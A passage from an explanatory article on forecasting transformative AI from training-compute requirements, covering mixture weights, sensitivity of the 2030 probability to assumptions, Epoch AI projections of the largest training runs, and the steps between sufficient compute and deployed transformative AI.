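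A forecaster who learns that no transformative AI has arrived has to change the weights on the curves. The curve centred on 29 put 33% of its probability below the cut-off, while the curve centred on 35 put less than 1% there, so the first fits the evidence less well and should lose weight. If each of the three curves starts with a weight of one third, the new weights are 38% for the curve centred on 35, 36% for 32 and 26% for 29. The chance of meeting the requirement by 2030 is then 49%. Cutting off each curve separately and averaging the results keeps the weights equal and gives 53%.

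Starting weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, ordered from the highest compute requirement to the lowest, give 36%. Reversing the weights gives 65%. Forecasters who agree on every distribution in the mixture can therefore still differ by 29 percentage points because they choose different starting weights.

A mixture should also allow for all the estimates being wrong. Cotra reserved a 10% probability for the requirement exceeding evolution's total compute. Doing the same here and splitting the other 90% equally among the three curves lowers the chance by 2030 from 49% to 44%.

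### Which assumptions matter most

The next table varies one assumption at a time from the middle case, which has a centre of 10^32 and a 55% chance by 2030.

| Assumption | Range | Chance by 2030 | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | Centre of 10^35 or 10^29 | 21% to 83% | 62 |
| Length of work | Ten-year or one-month tasks | 28% to 78% | 50 |
| Algorithmic progress | Twofold or sixfold a year | 39% to 80% | 41 |
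| Bar for "transformative" | All tasks or half of them | 55% to 80% | 25 |
| Spread | Standard deviation of 5 or 3 | 44% to 55% | 11 |
| Largest run in 2030 | 5 × 10^28 or 2 × 10^29 FLOP | 47% to 55% | 8 |

The table bases the effect of task length on the 4.6 orders of magnitude between one-month and ten-year tasks on METR's scale, with 10^32 halfway between them. For the bar, it assumes that all cognitive tasks require 10^32 and subtracts 2.5 orders of magnitude for half of them, based on Open Philanthropy's figures.

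The ranking depends on how wide a range you consider reasonable. If the range included algorithms improving tenfold a year, the third row would run from 39% to 91% and rank above the length of work. Sixfold is a reasonable limit for most purposes, because the higher published figures mainly describe how fast developers catch up with existing models.

The top two assumptions also interact, because a tenfold increase in length takes 5.6 orders of magnitude more compute with imitation but only 2.2 on METR's scale. If imitation is the only method, changing the required length by a factor of ten in either direction moves the chance between 5% and 94%, which would make length matter more than anything else in the table. A better training method therefore lowers the compute requirement and makes the forecast depend less on a guess about how many pages an expert must read.

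### How much compute 2030 will bring

In 2024, Epoch AI studied what might stop training runs from growing fourfold a year until 2030 and calculated the largest run each obstacle would allow.

| Obstacle | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electricity at one campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Electricity across the United States | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Supply of chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
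| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays inside the computation | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

A network has to finish some steps before it can start others, so at some point adding chips no longer makes a run faster. Electricity is the tightest limit, but developers can ease it by spreading a run over several sites. Google DeepMind has already trained models across multiple campuses, according to Epoch AI.

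In that analysis, Epoch AI expected a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP to need about 6 gigawatts, partly because it assumed runs would last three times as long as the 72 days Meta spent on Llama 3.1-405B. That assumption now looks doubtful. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 Epoch AI report that Google DeepMind commissioned, cites reports that frontier runs have settled at about two months. At the same power, a two-month run would reach only about 6 × 10^28 FLOP.

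The 2025 report assumes that training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year and projects 10^29 FLOP by 2030, half the earlier figure. That growth can't last much longer. The report puts a frontier run's share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 2.5% and expects capacity to grow 2.3-fold a year. If runs stay the same length, the share reaches 40% after five years of fourfold growth and passes 100% after five years of fivefold growth.

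Construction plans allow a separate check. Epoch AI's data from mid-2026 show Meta's Hyperion site reaching the equivalent of 3.7 million H100 chips in January 2028. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. A two-month training run that sustained 40% of that rate across all the chips would use about 8 × 10^27 FLOP.

In the same data, the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a doubling time of nine months for the leading systems. Extending these trends from Hyperion gives 5 × 10^28 to 8 × 10^28 FLOP at the start of 2030, and 1.2 × 10^29 to 2.7 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of that year.

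Based on the newest figures, 10^29 seems a reasonable central projection but not a cautious one. Reaching it from Astra's 10^27 in four years would require training runs to grow 3.2-fold a year. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. That would be about enough if training kept its share of the spending. But total computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold in a year. The capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI.

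If the largest training run of 2030 uses 10^29 FLOP instead of the 2 × 10^29 in the worked example, the three chances fall to 18%, 51% and 80%. If it uses only 10^28, which would mean that runs kept growing as slowly as they did between Grok 4 and Astra, they fall to 10%, 37% and 68%. An error of a factor of 20 in the size of that run therefore changes the chances less than an error of a factor of 1,000 in the compute requirement.

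### From enough compute to transformative AI

In Epoch AI's simulation, which combines these pieces, the median year in which effective compute first exceeds the requirement is 2029. A tenth of runs reach that point by 2025 and nine tenths by 2084. The chance of reaching it is 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100.

The distribution has a long tail because rapid growth in spending doesn't last. The model sets a maximum share of world output that anyone will spend on one training run, with an 80% interval from 0.0137% to 1.46%. Once spending approaches that share, it can grow only as fast as the economy. Algorithmic efficiency also has a limit. If training runs still fall short of the compute requirement by then, transformative AI may be decades away.

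Since 2025 has passed without transformative AI, we can remove the 10% of runs in which it had arrived by then. This lowers the chance of it arriving by 2030 from 57% to (57 − 10) ÷ 90, or about 52%. Using the corrected scaling law would raise the chance again.

Epoch AI warns that these outputs are not its overall view of when transformative AI will arrive. The model assumes that transformative AI arrives as soon as there is enough compute to train it, but several other things have to happen first, including a developer deciding to do the training run. Epoch AI wrote in 2024 that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is feasible only if someone is willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars, but it did not predict whether anyone would. In its 2025 report, it also named investment as a key uncertainty, because investors will continue only if they expect the larger models to earn enough.

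A successful training run also needs preparatory experiments and suitable data or tasks to train on. The 2025 report does not predict when AI will match skilled people at every cognitive task. It notes that current tests may leave out the tasks that are hardest for AI, and that models had not yet shown much improvement with scale on some tasks, such as proving a substantial new theorem without help. Closing some of those gaps may require new algorithms as well as more compute.

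Suppose there is a 51% chance that the largest feasible run in 2030 meets the requirement. Suppose also that a developer has a 70% chance of actually doing such a run by then, and that the run has a 60% chance of producing the expected ability:

0.51 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 21%

The last two numbers are only illustrations, but they show that the forecast probability of having enough compute can be more than twice that of transformative AI itself.

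Deployment then adds more time, because a finished model doesn't transform the world until people use it. Medicine is one of the slower cases. Epoch AI points out that any drug likely to pass clinical trials by 2030 was already in development in 2025, so AI is unlikely to add approved drugs before then, however good it becomes at research.

Some omissions instead make the simulation too pessimistic. It extrapolates past trends without accounting for the possibility that AI speeds up AI research or raises the income that pays for larger training runs. Epoch AI notes that such models can overstate the chance of a very long wait.
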